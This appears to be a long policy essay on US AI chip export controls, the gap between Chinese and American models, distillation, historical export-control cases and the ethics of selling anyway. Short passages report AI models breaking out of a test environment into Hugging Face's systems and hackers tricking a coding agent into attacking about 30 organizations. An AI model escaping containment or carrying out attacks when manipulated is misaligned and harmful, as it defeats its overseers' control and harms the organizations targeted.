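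Chinese developers say they don't have enough chips for all of this. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the bans on advanced chips were the company's problem and that money never had been. In its report on the V3.2 model, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower knowledge to a smaller training run. Justin Lin, who led the work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote far more to research. The prices that Chinese companies paid for H200s in October suggest the shortage is real, although it is also a convenient excuse for a company whose models are behind.

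Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, usually releases a major model every six months. It expects to need a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A developer's latest model is on average three months old if it releases one every six months, and six months old if it releases one a year. The slower schedule would therefore put Moonshot about three months further behind on average, even if each new model came as close to American models as before.

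Huang thinks better algorithms matter more than hardware, and Chinese developers do seem good at finding them. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found that DeepSeek V4 cost less to use than the most comparable American model on five of seven tests. In November another Chinese developer, Z.ai, released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company says performs like models with two to three trillion. But Z.ai was also working on GLM-5.5, which has about three trillion parameters. Z.ai would have had little reason to train the larger model if a better design could fully replace size.

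### How far behind Chinese models are

In May 2026 CAISI put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the best American models. Its method comes from school exams, where a statistician can work out how able each student is and how hard each question is from the same set of answers. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimated the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties from the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tasks. On its scale, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 3^(460 ÷ 200) ≈ 12.5 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time. To express the gap in months, CAISI looked for the American model whose performance was closest to V4's.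 That was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 performed as well as American models that were only two months old. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that aren't public, so developers had less chance to train for them.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July, made the gap look even smaller. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). But scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) noted that the 35 tests Moonshot published included none on cybersecurity and hardly any serious mathematics. The article also estimated K3's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined measure of many tests, and found a longer gap.

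| Estimate | Gap | Method |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 | 8 months | Tests in five fields, some of them not public |
| DeepSeek, the same model | 2 months | Tests that DeepSeek chose |
| Epoch AI, Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 | Epoch Capabilities Index |
| scaling01, Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 months | The same index, with a preliminary score for K3 |
| scaling01, Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 months | An index by the firm Artificial Analysis, mostly of coding and agent tasks |

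*Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (The Next Web, 2026) puts the gap at 2.7 percent, which can't be converted into months without knowing how fast scores are rising.

The broader estimates suggest a gap of five to eight months, at least for publicly available models. That is much smaller than the difference in chips would suggest. If better methods cut the cost of any given ability fourfold each year, as Amodei guessed, a computing lead of 4^(7 ÷ 12) ≈ 2.2 times would produce a seven-month gap. The American lead is about tenfold. Part of the discrepancy may arise because American chips are divided among several large developers and their customers. Following is also easier than leading, since the follower knows which ideas worked and can learn directly from the leader's models.

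### Distillation

In distillation, a developer puts questions to a stronger "teacher" model, keeps the good answers and trains a "student" model to produce similar ones. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a small example from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had another OpenAI model translate them. They then further trained one of Alibaba's Qwen models on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages.

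Training a student model on o1's outputs saves computing power because OpenAI had already done the trial and error through which o1 learned to solve problems. But the student must be fairly capable to begin with, and training and running it still takes chips.

In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. American officials had raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July, warning that some of it could be theft of intellectual property. The Chinese officials replied that distillation was a standard technique and said they were open to acting against theft, but promised nothing specific. Distillation is legal and common in other countries too, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' answers to build competing models.

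Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Some evidence comes from what happened when American companies made distillation harder. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, partly because of better safeguards against distillation, according to one of The Business Times' anonymous sources. Moonshot reportedly began distilling models from Google and Meta after OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). Both companies clearly found distillation useful, though nobody has shown how many months it saves them. Chinese developers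 have also improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since the autumn of 2025, according to scaling01. Large-scale distillation could explain this, but so could training specifically for well-known tests.

Distillation weakens chip controls, but if it accounts for most of China's progress, then that progress depends on access to American models. American companies can restrict that access, so what Americans do would still affect China's progress. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation would leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

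### What the Mythos delay achieved

From 24 February 2026, Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos. On 7 April the company announced the model and gave early access to defenders, eventually about 50 organizations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that after a month they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous model.

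Progress was much slower for open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By 22 May Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. By 2 November it had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of 629 fixes, about one in eight, according to its disclosure page (Anthropic, 2026). Other flaws were still waiting in the queue. The security company VulnCheck had checked the public list earlier and noted that Anthropic had reported less than 10 percent of its findings to maintainers.

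Finding flaws had become easy, but people still had to fix them. A serious flaw took two weeks on average to fix, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. If the 629 fixes took the seven months from April to November, the remaining 4,458 would take about four more years at the same pace. The true pace is probably faster, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. Still, a lead of a few extra months would help these projects little unless repairs also sped up. In June, Anthropic planned to shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them.

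Anthropic was not alone for long in having a model that could complete simulated network attacks. Britain's AI Security Institute had reported that Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulations. On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos, Anthropic released Fable 5, which had almost the same overall ability but came with safeguards against misuse. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that by 23 July, four publicly released closed models (models whose parameters are kept private) had completed one of the two simulations.

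Chinese developers had not caught up by then. The simulated attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached between 28 and 29. K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, and the two most reliable models did so six and seven times. In another test, the institutes gave the models 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The most serious outcome was a model running code of its own choosing, which the best models achieved in 20 cases on average and K3 in none.

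The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain this weakness. That would make sense if American models refuse to write attacks, because a model trained on their outputs would have no attacks to copy.

A success rate of one in ten may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 is 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88 percent. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British government estimate that a full attempt at a similar attack cost about £65 with the best public model of early 2026, so 20 attempts would cost about £1,300. However, the simulated network had no defenders, and in a real one each failed attempt might alert them. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any part of the attack.

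In July scaling01 forecast that Chinese models would reach Mythos's overall level around March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it, and that Moonshot might do so in late December 2026. Allowing for uncertainty, the forecasts put the lag at about 7 to 14 months. They predate the American rule on remote access, which could delay the Chinese models further.

### Whether China already had the chips

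Huang told Patel that China had the computing power for a model like Mythos and could combine its chips if it wanted to. He did not say how much computing power Mythos had needed, but he may well have been right about the country's total. If training such a model takes 100,000 H100s for three months, it uses 300,000 chip-months. A country with a million H100s has 12 million chip-months a year, so the training would take 2.5 percent of its annual computing power.

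A single developer with 30,000 H100s would need ten months for the final training run, and would have to stop serving customers and running experiments during that time. The ten months also exclude the experiments that taught Anthropic how to build the model. Developers could combine their chips only if rival companies gave up their own projects or Beijing forced them to. Huang could therefore be right about how many chips China had, and Patel could still be right that having fewer chips would delay Chinese developers.

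Chinese developers had no equivalent of Mythos in July, which is evidence against the idea that they would reach each level of capability at about the same time as American ones whatever chips they had. It doesn't prove that chips were the obstacle, since Chinese developers may have lacked the methods or focused on other things.

### What the leader does with the time

Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model is a fairly good example of a company using its lead for safety. But a lead guarantees little, because the decision was up to Anthropic, and competition among American developers limits how long any of them can wait.

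A lead can also create danger at home. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its most capable models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI was running them with reduced safeguards in a test environment that it believed was isolated. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who set up the test for failing to contain the models properly. Keeping chips from China does not prevent such accidents, and racing to stay ahead could make them more likely.

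American models can help China's hackers directly, too. In September 2025 Anthropic found that hackers, whom it believed the Chinese state sponsored, had tricked its coding agent into attacking about 30 organizations. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the detailed work. The hackers didn't need a Chinese model or any advanced chips of their own. A lead in models protects people from such attacks only if the leading companies control who uses their models.

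The evidence for Huang's worry that restrictions cut off dialogue is mixed. The two governments kept talking under the chip controls. They met in Chengdu and agreed in September on a hotline. Washington announced its remote-access rule two days before a summit in Shenzhen at which Trump was expected to meet Xi Jinping. The Chengdu meeting produced no firm commitments, though, and nobody can know whether the governments would have agreed on more without the controls. Huang offered no evidence on contact between researchers, which he considered most important.

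There is better evidence that ability spreads through open models. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average. Its method favors open models, because it counts one as having caught up unless the closed model is better by a statistically clear margin. *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* reports a six-month gap under a stricter test. The lag in hacking ability may be longer, but it is shrinking. The best open model scored 24 percent on the Chrome test in June and 32 percent in July.

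A lead in computing power protects against any given AI ability only for a limited time, because open models stay in circulation. Chips still affect how soon the next open model arrives, since Chinese companies develop many of the best ones. They also affect how many copies of that model an attacker can run. But the AI-run attacks that Woodward and Rogoyski reviewed mostly exploited familiar weaknesses, such as default passwords and outdated software, which defenders can fix without waiting for a better model.

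## Earlier cases: encryption, satellites and armed drones

Long before AI chips, the United States had to decide whether to withhold goods that foreigners might get elsewhere. Other suppliers took over within a few years in some cases but hardly did in others. US export law has a test, called foreign availability, for whether foreigners can get a good elsewhere, and the market-first argument is in effect that AI chips pass it.

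### What the law counts as available

The criteria are in Part 768 of the export regulations, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*. A foreign product has to meet all four:

- The buyer's country makes it or can get it from a third country.
- The supplier is outside US jurisdiction.
- There is enough of it to make the American control ineffective.
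- Its quality is comparable, judging by such things as function, performance, upkeep and service life.

For China and other "controlled countries", "enough" means a quantity that meets the country's military needs, so that American exports would not add significantly to its military potential.

An exporter whose licence application fails has 90 days to submit evidence that the product is available abroad, such as catalogs, sales receipts or eyewitness reports. Exporters can also ask the government at any time to lift the control. The Commerce Secretary then has four months to decide. If the Secretary finds that the product is available, the Secretary approves the licence or lifts the control, unless the President overrides the finding on national security grounds. An override lasts six months, or up to 18 with an extension, during which the government must negotiate with the supplying countries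 to end the supply. If the talks fail, the control ends. Negotiating makes sense when the supplier is an ally, but there is little to negotiate when the supplier is the rival.

The procedure has affected the chip industry before. In February 2015 the Commerce Department found that China could get plasma etching machines, which carve patterns into silicon, from the Chinese company AMEC, and then lifted the control on them. In October 2023 Washington began to control some etching machines again. The regulation is badly out of date. Its list of controlled countries still includes Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which joined NATO in 2004.

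Congress took a looser approach in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, printed in the United States Code's *Export Control Reform* (2019). It stated that controls imposed by one country alone on widely available goods "generally are less effective", and that the government should limit them to protecting specific security and foreign policy interests. The Commerce Secretary must set up a process for assessing foreign products, but the act doesn't require a control to end if a product passes. Both sides can quote the act, because its statement that controls are "most effective" when several countries apply them together supports recruiting allies as much as it supports selling.

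### Applying the criteria to the H200

Part 768 doesn't formally cover the H200, because it applies only to goods that the government controls for "national security" reasons, and the entry for advanced AI chips lists "regional stability" instead. Applying the criteria to the H200 is still a useful exercise.

Huawei's Ascend 910C easily meets the first condition, since Huawei assembles it in China. Huawei is also outside US jurisdiction. However, many of its chips contain processor dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea, and how far a foreign product depends on American technology is a factor under the regulation.

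The evidence on quality is mixed. Huawei's 910C has about three quarters of the H200's TPP, well above the 4,800 at which the strictest controls begin. But it performs worse in practice than its TPP suggests, and McGuire points out that Huawei doesn't plan to make a chip better than the H200 until the Ascend 960, due in the last quarter of 2027.

Whether Huawei can supply enough chips depends on whose needs count. If the Chinese military wanted 100,000 AI chips, Huawei's estimated output for 2026 would be 15 times that, and the H200 would probably pass the quantity test. If the aim is to limit what all of China can train and run, the H200 fails, because three million H200s would equal more than three years of that output. The definition comes from the Cold War, when officials worried about what an army could buy, and it doesn't cover a commercial developer training a dangerous model.

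American officials seem to have been more impressed by Huawei. Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports* quotes an insider who said officials had concluded that Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026. Three million 910Cs would have about 76 percent of the TPP of as many H200s, which nearly passes even on the broader reading. But at eight stacks each, they would need 24 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and China's foreign stockpile and expected production for the year together came to about 15 million.

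### Strong encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the Cold War the US government treated encryption products as munitions. Diffie and Landau (2000) explain in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that when officials license civilian goods with military uses, they consider whether the buyer could get the same thing elsewhere. The arms rules have no such step, so treating encryption as a munition let officials refuse a sale even if the refusal would achieve nothing.

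The rules limited the length of the key, measured in bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. In 1992 the government agreed to approve products with keys of up to 40 bits quickly, though an ordinary computer could find such a key in about a month. A 56-bit key takes

2⁵⁶ ÷ 2⁴⁰ = 2¹⁶ = 65,536

times as long, or more than 5,000 years on the same machine. But computers improved quickly. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, used a purpose-built machine that cost less than $250,000 to find a 56-bit key in 56 hours. In September the government relaxed its rules to allow freer export of 56-bit products. By then customers wanted 128 bits.

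On 14 January 2000 the US government largely abandoned its limits on encryption exports. Companies could export encryption of any strength to most private customers after a technical review, and "retail" products even to most foreign governments.

Critics had long argued that the controls were futile. In *The Myth of Superiority of American Encryption Products*, a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, Wolfe argued that foreign products were at least as good as American ones because Americans had no monopoly on the mathematics. The best evidence for this came from *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, in which Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) found 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 18 months earlier. At least 167 used strong encryption, and on average their quality was comparable to that of American products. Americans for Computer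 Privacy, an industry group that opposed the controls, paid for part of the survey.

Hoffman and colleagues also cite Brokat, a German company that grew directly out of the controls. German banks couldn't get strong encryption in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers, so Brokat sold it to them. Within four years it had 250 employees and half of the European market for internet banking software. By then encryption made up at most a tenth of its revenue, because it had used that opening to sell banks other software. Huang fears that Huawei will do much the same with chips. But Brokat filed for insolvency in November 2001.

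Encryption would probably have passed the foreign availability test, but President Clinton ruled out applying the test in November 1996, in the same order that moved most encryption from the arms list to the Commerce Department's list. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), he had decided that exports could do harm even if comparable foreign products existed, and that making the facts about those products public would reveal secrets.

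The secrecy was convenient for the government, but Clinton's main point had some merit. The controls were meant to let American intelligence agencies keep reading foreign communications, which depended on how many people used strong encryption, not how many products offered it. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency, summarized by Hoffman and colleagues, found that American software still dominated world markets. Most people used whatever encryption came with their software, and American companies often sold one weak version everywhere because making two was expensive. The controls therefore also kept strong encryption from many Americans. Even Diffie and Landau, who opposed the controls, thought the policy had succeeded for 40 of its 50 years.

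Foreign competition was only one reason the controls ended. The internet made encryption necessary for ordinary businesses. Programmers published their code online, where a licence requirement was hard to enforce, and a federal appeals court ruled that publishing it was protected speech. A bill to loosen the rules was heading to the House floor. Vice President Al Gore, who was running for president, needed Silicon Valley's support. European governments also stopped cooperating after reports that an American surveillance network had spied on their companies. In June 2000 the European Union ended controls on encryption trade among its members and with close partners, and the United States matched this a month later.

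Suspicion of American products also hurt sales. In 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper Chip, which would encrypt phone calls while the government kept a copy of every key. New America's *Lessons From the Crypto Wars* reports that only two of 320 public comments on the plan were favorable. By 1998, foreign customers were often being told that all American encryption had a back door, according to an advisory committee quoted by Hoffman and colleagues. Chinese officials have made the same accusation about the H20.

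*Confronting a Crisis*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, warned that the controls could cost American companies up to $60 billion in sales by the end of the decade. But the Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls* notes that lost sales exaggerate the loss to the country. It cites an estimate of between $500 million and $14 billion for the direct loss from all American export controls.

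The end of the controls doesn't seem to have driven foreign encryption products off the market or led to a rapid increase in their number. In *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*, Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016) found 546 products from outside the United States. A 1999 survey had found more, but the two surveys used different methods.

Encryption is a poor comparison for chips, though people who think controls are futile often cite it. Anyone with a published algorithm can write encryption software, and copies cost nothing, so one good foreign product can supply the whole world. A Chinese company with a perfect copy of the H200's design would still need factories that could make millions of the chips.

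### Satellites and Chinese rockets

In February 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying a satellite built by the American company Loral crashed seconds after takeoff. Loral's engineers helped investigate the crash, and members of Congress feared that the engineers' advice would improve Chinese missiles. A new law put commercial satellites under the same export rules as weapons from 15 March 1999. American companies then needed State Department approval to export satellites and parts, and even to discuss technical details with customers in allied countries.

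European manufacturers could already make good communications satellites, so they had an easy opportunity. The French company Alcatel, whose satellite business later became part of Thales Alenia Space, offered satellites with no parts covered by the American arms rules. Its customers could therefore use cheap Chinese rockets, which were off limits to owners of American satellites. One of these satellites went up in 2005 and several more followed. China also developed its own large communications satellite and launched one for Nigeria in 2007, which failed after 18 months, and one for Venezuela in 2008.

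American satellite companies lost market share, but sources disagree about how much and why. The Aerospace Industries Association, which represents American manufacturers, said the American share of satellite exports fell from 73 percent in 1995 to 25 percent in 2005. *The Economist* reported in 2008 that the American share of commercial satellite manufacturing had dropped from an average of 83 percent before 1999 to 50 percent. The association's figures start four years before the rules changed in 1999, so they may include earlier losses.

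Other things changed at the same time. Telecoms companies had ordered too many satellites in the late 1990s, and several went bankrupt. European manufacturers had merged and become stronger. The market was also small, with about 20 orders a year for large communications satellites, so each order was worth about five percentage points of market share. If two or three customers preferred a European design for reasons unrelated to export policy, the shift could be mistaken for an effect of that policy. American companies probably lost some sales because of the new rules, since some customers openly asked for satellites free of American parts, but it isn't certain that the rules caused the whole decline.

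The European alternative also turned out to depend on American suppliers. In 2013 Aeroflex, an American maker of electronic parts, agreed to pay $8 million over unlicensed exports, including parts that had ended up in Chinese satellites. Thales Alenia then gave up its line of supposedly unrestricted satellites. American jurisdiction can extend to products made abroad, as it did when Washington stopped TSMC from making Huawei's chips.

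Chinese rockets improved despite the original aim of the new rules. From late 1996 to 2009 they made 75 launches in a row without a failure. American advice may have helped at the start, but if it did, the rules came too late to prevent that.

In January 2013 Congress let the President loosen the rules, and most commercial satellites returned to the Commerce Department's list in 2014. Exports to China remained banned. It is hard to tell whether American manufacturers won customers back, because orders for large satellites collapsed a few years later and SpaceX began building thousands of small ones for itself.

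### Armed drones

In 1987, the United States, five other Western countries and Japan announced the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal agreement to stop the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. The group later grew to 35 members, which do not include China. Members agreed to refuse almost all exports of missiles and unmanned aircraft that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometers. The American Reaper drone can carry about 1,700 kilograms and fly well over 1,000 kilometers, so the agreement treated it much like a ballistic missile.

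For years the United States sold armed drones only to Britain and a few other close allies. It turned down Jordan and the United Arab Emirates, among others, and both bought Chinese drones instead, as did Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Egypt. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which tracks arms transfers, China delivered 153 armed drones to 13 countries between 2014 and 2018, up from ten drones to two countries in the previous five years. The United States delivered five between 2014 and 2018, all to Britain. The political scientists Michael Horowitz, Joshua Schwartz and Matthew Fuhrmann found that 18 countries obtained armed drones between 2011 and 2019, 11 of them from China.

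Turkey, a NATO member, asked for armed American drones, never got them and developed its own. The Bayraktar TB2 carries only about 150 kilograms, far below the agreement's limit, and costs much less than a Reaper. More than 30 countries have ordered it. Canada stopped supplying the TB2's camera in October 2020 because Azerbaijan had used the drones against Armenian forces, and Turkey switched to a Turkish camera.

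Armed drones are probably the best historical case for the market-first argument. Buyers got them anyway, the United States lost the sales and any say over how the drones were used, and two new exporters gained experience. But the missile agreement wasn't the only reason for the lost sales. The older Predator drone carried less than 500 kilograms, so Washington could have sold it under the agreement, but it still refused many requests for other reasons. Many buyers also couldn't have afforded Reapers.

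The Chinese drones that countries bought instead were often worse, too. In 2019 Jordan put its CH-4s up for sale, and the Pentagon's inspector general reported that only one of Iraq's more than ten CH-4s was fully fit to fly. But a poor drone can still carry out an air strike, so refusing to sell limited buyers less than the difference in quality suggests.

On 24 July 2020 the Trump administration announced that it would treat drones that fly slower than 800 kilometers an hour as if they belonged to the agreement's less restricted category. That included the Reaper, whose top speed is under 500. In November it proposed to sell the United Arab Emirates up to 18 of a newer version for about $3 billion, together with F-35 fighters. The Emirates suspended talks on the package in December 2021, citing the cost and American limits on how it could operate the aircraft. It already had other suppliers,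 which made it easier to refuse those terms.

### Tanks, fighters and other arms

The Trump administration used the "someone else will" argument in 2019, when Congress voted to stop arms transfers to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, studied the argument, and its researcher Elias Yousif summarized the study in Defense One's *'If We Don't Sell Them Arms, Someone Else Will' Is a Myth*.

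Yousif accepts that buyers can change suppliers but argues that they lose a great deal by doing so. Some advanced systems have only one or a few makers, and those makers' governments may agree among themselves not to sell. A country that has bought American weapons for decades has American spare parts, workshops and training, few of which will suit a Russian or Chinese replacement. While it builds a second supply and training system, its forces may be less ready to fight. It also risks losing American military support, which is often the real reason for buying American.

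These are good reasons to expect switching to be slow, but the summary doesn't measure how often buyers switch. Egypt is a counterexample to slow switching. The United States held back F-16 fighters in October 2013, after the Egyptian army overthrew the elected president. In February 2015 Egypt signed a contract for 24 French Rafales. Washington released the F-16s the next month, but Egypt later bought Russian MiG-29s as well. Egypt had kept some French and Soviet equipment for decades, which made switching easier.

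Saudi Arabia would find it much harder to replace an air force built largely around American F-15s. Yousif's argument is also strongest for friendly countries that want American protection. China isn't one of them, so its AI developers face only the practical difficulties of switching. Those are far smaller for a large company that can rewrite its software than for an air force that has to retrain its pilots.

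### Huang's telecoms example

In his interview with Patel, Huang offered his own precedent, the American telecoms industry. He said the policies Patel favored had left the industry "policied out of basically the world", so that the United States no longer controlled its own telecommunications. He didn't say which policies he meant.

The United States did lose its largest makers of telephone-network equipment. Lucent, which AT&T spun off in 1996, was one of the world's biggest, with $38 billion of revenue in 1999. It grew partly by lending new phone companies the money to buy its equipment. When those companies failed in the telecoms crash, Lucent lost the sales and the loans. It had also been late with the fastest optical equipment, and American regulators later accused it of improperly booking more than $1 billion of revenue. Its shares fell from over $80 in December 1999 to less than a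 dollar in October 2002. In 2006 it merged with the French company Alcatel.

Nortel, which had beaten Lucent to that optical equipment, was Canadian. In 2000 it made up about a third of the Toronto stock market's main index. It then went through the same crash and an accounting scandal, and filed for bankruptcy in January 2009.

Huawei, founded in 1987, gained from both failures. It charged low prices and could offer customers large credit lines from Chinese state banks. In 2012 it overtook Sweden's Ericsson as the largest maker of telecoms equipment.

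Export controls played little part in this. Lucent and Motorola made and sold equipment in China during the 1990s, and Huawei grew while competing with them there. The main American restrictions on Huawei came after 2012, by which time Lucent and Nortel were already gone. If anything, this history is evidence against Huang's strategy, since American companies stayed in the Chinese market and still lost to a Chinese rival.

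Huang has a point if he means policy in general. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 encouraged the new phone companies that later went bankrupt, and the United States let its mobile operators choose among competing standards while Europe agreed on one. But neither policy was a refusal to sell. Ericsson and Finland's Nokia faced the same competition from Huawei and survived, which suggests that the American companies' own decisions mattered a great deal.

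### When rivals filled the gap

| Good | How hard to copy | Other suppliers | Did allies also restrict sales? | Could buyers switch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Easy | Companies in 35 countries by 1999 | Partly, until 2000 | Yes, but most kept the American default |
| Satellites | Hard | Europe at once, China within a decade | No | Yes, with each new order |
| Armed drones | Moderate | China, then Turkey | Mostly, but China was not bound | Yes, most had none before |
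| Fighters | Very hard | A handful of countries | Varies | Slowly and at great cost |
| AI chips | Very hard | Mainly Huawei and smaller Chinese companies | Partly, on chipmaking equipment | Large buyers can, at moderate cost |

Rivals moved fastest where a capable supplier already existed outside American control. European companies already knew how to build satellites in 1999 and only had to learn how to avoid American parts. China has no such supplier for AI chips. AMD and Google are American, and the best factories, in Taiwan and South Korea, use American technology, which makes them subject to US rules. This is the largest difference between chips and the older cases, and it helps the controls work as long as the allies cooperate.

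How hard a product is to copy matters less if buyers will accept a worse one. Chinese drones were inferior to Reapers but good enough for many buyers. Similarly, Huawei's chips may already be good enough for much everyday inference, though they are much less adequate for training frontier models. The drone case therefore suggests that controls will fail first in inference.

The buyers also differ. Jordan wanted drones and had no plan to export them, so an American sale might have kept it as a customer for years. China is both the customer for AI chips and the home of the rival supplier, Huawei. American sales there might take orders from Huawei for a while, but the government would still have reason to want a supplier of its own.

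## The moral argument that someone else will sell anyway

In July 2002 Tony Blair, then Britain's prime minister, defended arms exports with the familiar argument that if Britain stopped, "someone else supplies the arms that we supply", as Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will* quotes him. The history of withheld goods shows that such predictions are sometimes wrong. But even if Britain's customers would have bought the same weapons elsewhere, it isn't obvious that Britain was entitled to sell them.

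### The no-difference argument

The argument has three premises:

1. If we refuse to sell, another seller will supply the same goods.
2. So nobody will be worse off if we sell than if we refuse.
3. An act that leaves nobody worse off is not wrong.

Therefore it is not wrong to sell.

This argument appeals most to consequentialists, who judge acts by their results. Glover (1975), in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, examined it through British arms sales to South Africa and a scientist who takes a job in chemical weapons research. He noted that the argument would also excuse working as a hired killer or a police torturer, since somebody else can always be found to do it. But he thought anyone who cares mainly about consequences would find it very hard to refute.

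The usual reply is "What if everyone did that?" Glover, following the philosopher David Lyons, thought this reply fails because a fair description of the scientist's act has to include that a replacement is waiting. If every scientist took such a job only when an equally able person would otherwise take it, there would be no more weapons research than before.

Glover distinguished the argument that someone else will sell anyway from the argument that a single contribution is too small to matter. A company that adds one crate of rifles to a huge arsenal could make the second argument even if nobody else would have supplied the crate.

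### How sure the seller has to be

Premise 1 requires more than another willing seller. Christensen's *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* lists what a government would need to know: how much the buyer wants and when, what other suppliers could deliver by then, at what price, and whether their governments might refuse a licence. If Britain charges less than its rivals, the buyer can spend the savings on more weapons. The buyer presumably chose Britain because it offered something better or cheaper, so the natural starting assumption is that the sale makes a difference.

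In September 2014, Hong Kong police fired British-made tear gas at peaceful protesters. Philip Hammond, the foreign secretary, called the gas's origin rather immaterial because "They could buy CS gas from the US." The following year, Britain issued a licence for unlimited quantities of tear gas and other riot equipment. Christensen points out that a government that doesn't know how much it has allowed a company to sell can hardly know that the sales make no difference.

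At best, then, a seller can usually be fairly confident of being replaced. Take a sale that will earn $20 million and supply weapons that will kill 100 people. The seller is 90 percent sure that a rival would otherwise supply the same weapons. Refusing therefore has a 10 percent chance of saving 100 lives, which is worth as much as saving ten lives for certain. If we value each life at $10 million, roughly what American regulators use when they assess safety rules, the expected harm from selling is

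(1 − 0.9) × 100 × $10 million = $100 million

or five times the profit. The seller would have to be more than 98 percent sure of being replaced before the profit was larger than the expected harm.

Even this calculation is too kind to the seller, because a rival that steps in also earns the profit. If we count everyone's profits equally, and the rival would earn as much, the world loses the $20 million only when nobody replaces the sale:

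expected benefit of refusing = (1 − chance of replacement) × (harm − profit)

Refusing is then worthwhile whenever the harm is greater than the profit, unless replacement is certain. A high chance of replacement reduces the benefit of refusing but can't turn it into a loss. The seller may care more about its own profit than a rival's, but then it can't claim to be judging the sale by its consequences for everyone.

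Parfit (1984) warned in *Reasons and Persons* against ignoring small chances when the stakes are high or when people take the same chance many times. Nuclear engineers who disregarded every one-in-a-million risk would soon cause a disaster, because a reactor has many parts and runs for many days. Similarly, if a government approves 100 arms sales, each with a 90 percent chance that a rival would make the sale instead, it should expect about ten of them to do harm that it could have prevented by refusing.

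### Side effects and insults

Even if a rival would deliver the same goods, refusing can have other effects. Glover's scientist could look for more useful work. His refusal might also make weapons research slightly less respectable among his colleagues, whereas if he took the job, the applicants he beat would probably just complain about the shortage of jobs. He could also campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite.

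Some of these effects reinforce themselves, and Glover calls these spirals. When people sell a currency, others lose confidence and sell too. Similarly, one country's refusal to supply a regime could encourage another to refuse, and one country's sale could give others an excuse to sell. But nobody can reliably predict when a spiral will start, and an obscure chemist with a family to feed probably won't start one. Glover accepts that side effects do not always justify a refusal.

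Christensen, who calls the replacement version the "inconsequence argument", identifies insult as a harm that each seller adds to, even when a rival would make the same sale. If Britain sells a regime its tear gas, France doesn't sell it the same tear gas, so the physical harm happens once. But both countries can offer to sell. Britain has invited Bahrain and Saudi Arabia, among others, to the arms fair that London hosts every two years. The people whom such regimes mistreat can reasonably conclude that the host gives their interests very little weight, so each offer or invitation insults them again, however many other countries have made one.

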